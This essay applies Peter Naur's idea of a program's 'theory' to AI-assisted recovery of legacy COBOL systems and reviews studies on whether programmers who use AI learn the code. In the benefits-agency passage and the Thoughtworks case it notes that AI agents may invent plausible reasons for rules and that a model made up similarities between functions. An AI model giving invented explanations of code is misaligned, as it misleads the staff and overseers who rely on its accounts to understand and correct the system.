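Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, thought that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers gain, which he called their theory of the program. A programmer who has the theory can say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify why it is written that way, and see how best to fit in a change. Seeing this requires noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought that people can't write down rules for noticing such similarities, any more than they can for recognising a face.

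His best example is a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend to handle a larger language. The second group had the annotated source code, long written discussions of the design, and the first group's advice. It still proposed, several times, additions that would have ruined the design, even though the documents described the features it should have used. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without that advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but programmers had added so many patches that it was no longer useful.

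Naur says a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep producing useful results for years, and people notice only when they want a change that nobody knows how to make. He advises a new team to discard the old program text and solve the problem from scratch, which he thinks would probably take no more work than reviving it.

Naur's examples show that documents are a poor way to pass on a design, but not that relearning is impossible. He allows that a new team might build a different theory of an old program, with great effort and some mismatches. If that theory lets the team predict the program's behavior and change it safely, the team understands the program, whether or not the original programmers would have agreed. The Guix developers did something similar when they worked out again how to build their tools from scratch.

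A new team may need more than programmers. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) found in interviews that the theory of a scientific program develops between people who know different things, such as the science, the code and the machines it runs on. At the benefits agency, that would mean bringing in lawyers and caseworkers. Because the agency's AI agents rewrote the software, perhaps no person ever had a theory of the current version. Staff can question the agents, which they can't do with a document, but an agent asked why a rule exists may make up a plausible reason.

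### Using AI to explain old code

Companies have begun to use AI on programs that are dead in Naur's sense. Many are written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959 that banks and governments still depend on.

Palanisamy and Thiagarajan (2025), in *From Black Box to Blueprint*, describe a harder case from their work at the consultancy Thoughtworks. Their client had a system with nearly 350 screens and more than 650 database tables, but no experts who understood it. The source code for the system's central part was missing, which left 45 compiled files with thousands of functions each.

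They first gave an AI model all the functions at once, which was more than it could process. When they split the functions into batches, the model described many unrelated ones as similar, and checking showed that much of this similarity was made up. Translating one function at a time produced pieces of text that nobody could verify or connect to each other.

The team made progress when they started from one task that users did on screen. They found the name of a database table in the compiled code and traced which functions led to it, which narrowed the search from more than 4,000 functions to about 40. The model then described these in several passes, using what the team had learned about neighbouring functions. The team accidentally told the model what they were hoping to find, and its descriptions began to lean that way, so they had to start again with a model that hadn't been told.

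The team recorded where each claim came from and confirmed it with at least two sources. They also reviewed the finished description with administrators and users, who knew what the system did but not how it worked. This gave the team independent ways to check the same facts. But they covered only one part of the system and gave no error rate, and the client then hired another firm for the full job.

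*Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (Kalohia, 2026) gives error counts for an analysis of 3.4 million lines of code from a financial company. Ordinary software first mapped how the programs fitted together. An AI model then wrote out the business rules in plain language, with links to the code behind them. Experts judged 93 per cent of a sample of the rules correct. The table compares the whole process with analysis by hand.

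| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in the analysis | 5,492 | 5,950 |
| Hours of work | 10,886 | 3,320 |
| Lines covered per hour | About 313 | About 1,020 |

AI made the work more than three times as fast, with 8 per cent more errors. Human review was mandatory throughout, but a reviewer who checks only the rules on the list won't notice missing ones, which Kalohia names among the tool's main weaknesses. The company could measure the errors because it still had people who could analyse COBOL by hand. An organisation that had lost those people couldn't make the comparison.

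Other evaluations have this problem too. Lei, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations*, had AI describe 14 public COBOL projects. Its summaries were rated at least as good as the existing description for 9 of the 11 projects that had a usable one, but another AI model did the rating. They also looked for human comments to compare with the AI's explanations, but only 243 of 2,316 functions had comments that two reviewers accepted as correct. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) starts from the same difficulty, that most old COBOL has no reliable documentation and the programmers who wrote it have often retired.

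Claims about time savings need similar care. Slashdot reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley used its own AI tool to review nine million lines of old code, saving its developers an estimated 280,000 hours. At the speed of Kalohia's human analysts, reviewing that much code by hand would take only about 29,000 hours. The bank may be counting other work, or its code may be harder to read.

### Whether the understanding stays with the person

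All these projects produced descriptions, but none tested whether anybody could work on the code afterwards without AI. Researchers have tested this on smaller tasks.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programs with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing both programs in full. Then everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

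The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

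Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they had asked for.

| What they asked the AI for | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code first, then explanations of it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Explanations of concepts only | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| All the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
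| A few questions, then all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeated help with finding and fixing errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69 per cent, about the same as people without AI. The other 12 averaged 33 per cent. The groups are tiny, though, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

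A larger experiment avoids that problem because the researchers chose what kind of help the AI gave. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later unaided exam. A second group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127 per cent better on the practice problems, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of students without AI. This is better evidence than the Trio study that the type of help matters, although the hints did not improve exam results compared with having no AI.

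Two later experiments tested whether people understood code they had just produced. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a simple web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent built better games faster but knew much less about their own code. Beginners with the agent did as well as experts on the game, so a teacher could not have told from the games alone which students understood their code.

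*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports a smaller difference. Its 35 participants wrote one short piece of code themselves and another with a chatbot, then searched both for faults that the researchers had added. On average, they found 11 per cent more faults in the code they had written themselves and took 20 per cent less time. The difference was clearest among people who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task. The paper also cites an experiment with 21 developers that found no major difference in understanding between those who used AI and those who didn't.

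One study found that AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, both times without AI. Most of those who used it asked it to explain things. The few who had it write for them handed in better essays in the first session but had lost that advantage by the second.

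This does not necessarily contradict the Trio study. Writing an essay takes time that a student could spend reading, and AI freed some of that time. In programming, much of the learning seems to come from writing the code and dealing with the errors. People who want to relearn a system should therefore identify which part of the work teaches them about it and do that part themselves.

Managers may not notice when people stop learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared mathematics problems that AI solves easily with ones that it doesn't. After ChatGPT came out, students did worse on the first kind in supervised tests but better in unsupervised ones, where they could use AI. Similarly, software developers in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) say that a team may not discover that it doesn't understand its own code until something breaks or the team has to change the code.

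All these experiments used small tasks on subjects people already understood well, so the explanations were probably mostly right. Nobody seems to have tested whether a team can use AI to relearn a large system that no person understands, and then run it for a year without AI.

### Teacher or interpreter

An AI has taught people a system if they can later manage the system without it. The benefits agency could test this by taking the AI away for a day. Staff would predict the payments for twenty households they had never seen, then look for faults that a colleague had planted in a copy of the software. If they could do neither, they would still depend on the AI to understand the software, however clear its explanations had seemed.

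People can stop needing the AI when the system is small and stable, and when they do enough of the work themselves to find out where they are wrong. For example, staff might relearn the eligibility rules for housing benefit by asking the AI to explain a rule, working out some claims by hand and comparing their answers with the statute. Similarly, an AI can help a mathematician write out a proof that others can then follow without it.

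In other cases people will need AI every time. Conffab's *COBOL and AI*, a summary of a conference talk, describes a five-million-line COBOL system whose engineers may have to deal with a failed job at two in the morning. The speaker's team used AI to extract what the system's 2,000 regular jobs do, so that staff could look it up. An engineer fixing one job that night has little reason to learn the others.

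People can also stay dependent on AI because the system changes too fast. Ten analysts who each worked 1,600 hours a year at the speeds in Kalohia's study could cover about 5 million lines by hand, or 16 million with AI. If the agency's agents rewrote 20 million lines a year, the analysts would fall further behind even with AI's help. Covering a line once is also much less than understanding it. To catch up, the analysts would need the agents to make fewer changes, or would have to choose a smaller part of the system to understand properly.

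The custody clause would be a sensible part to choose, but staff would have to learn it from the statute and the lawyers who work with it. If they learned it from the agents, they might be able to calculate every payment without AI and still get the same payments wrong as the agents do.
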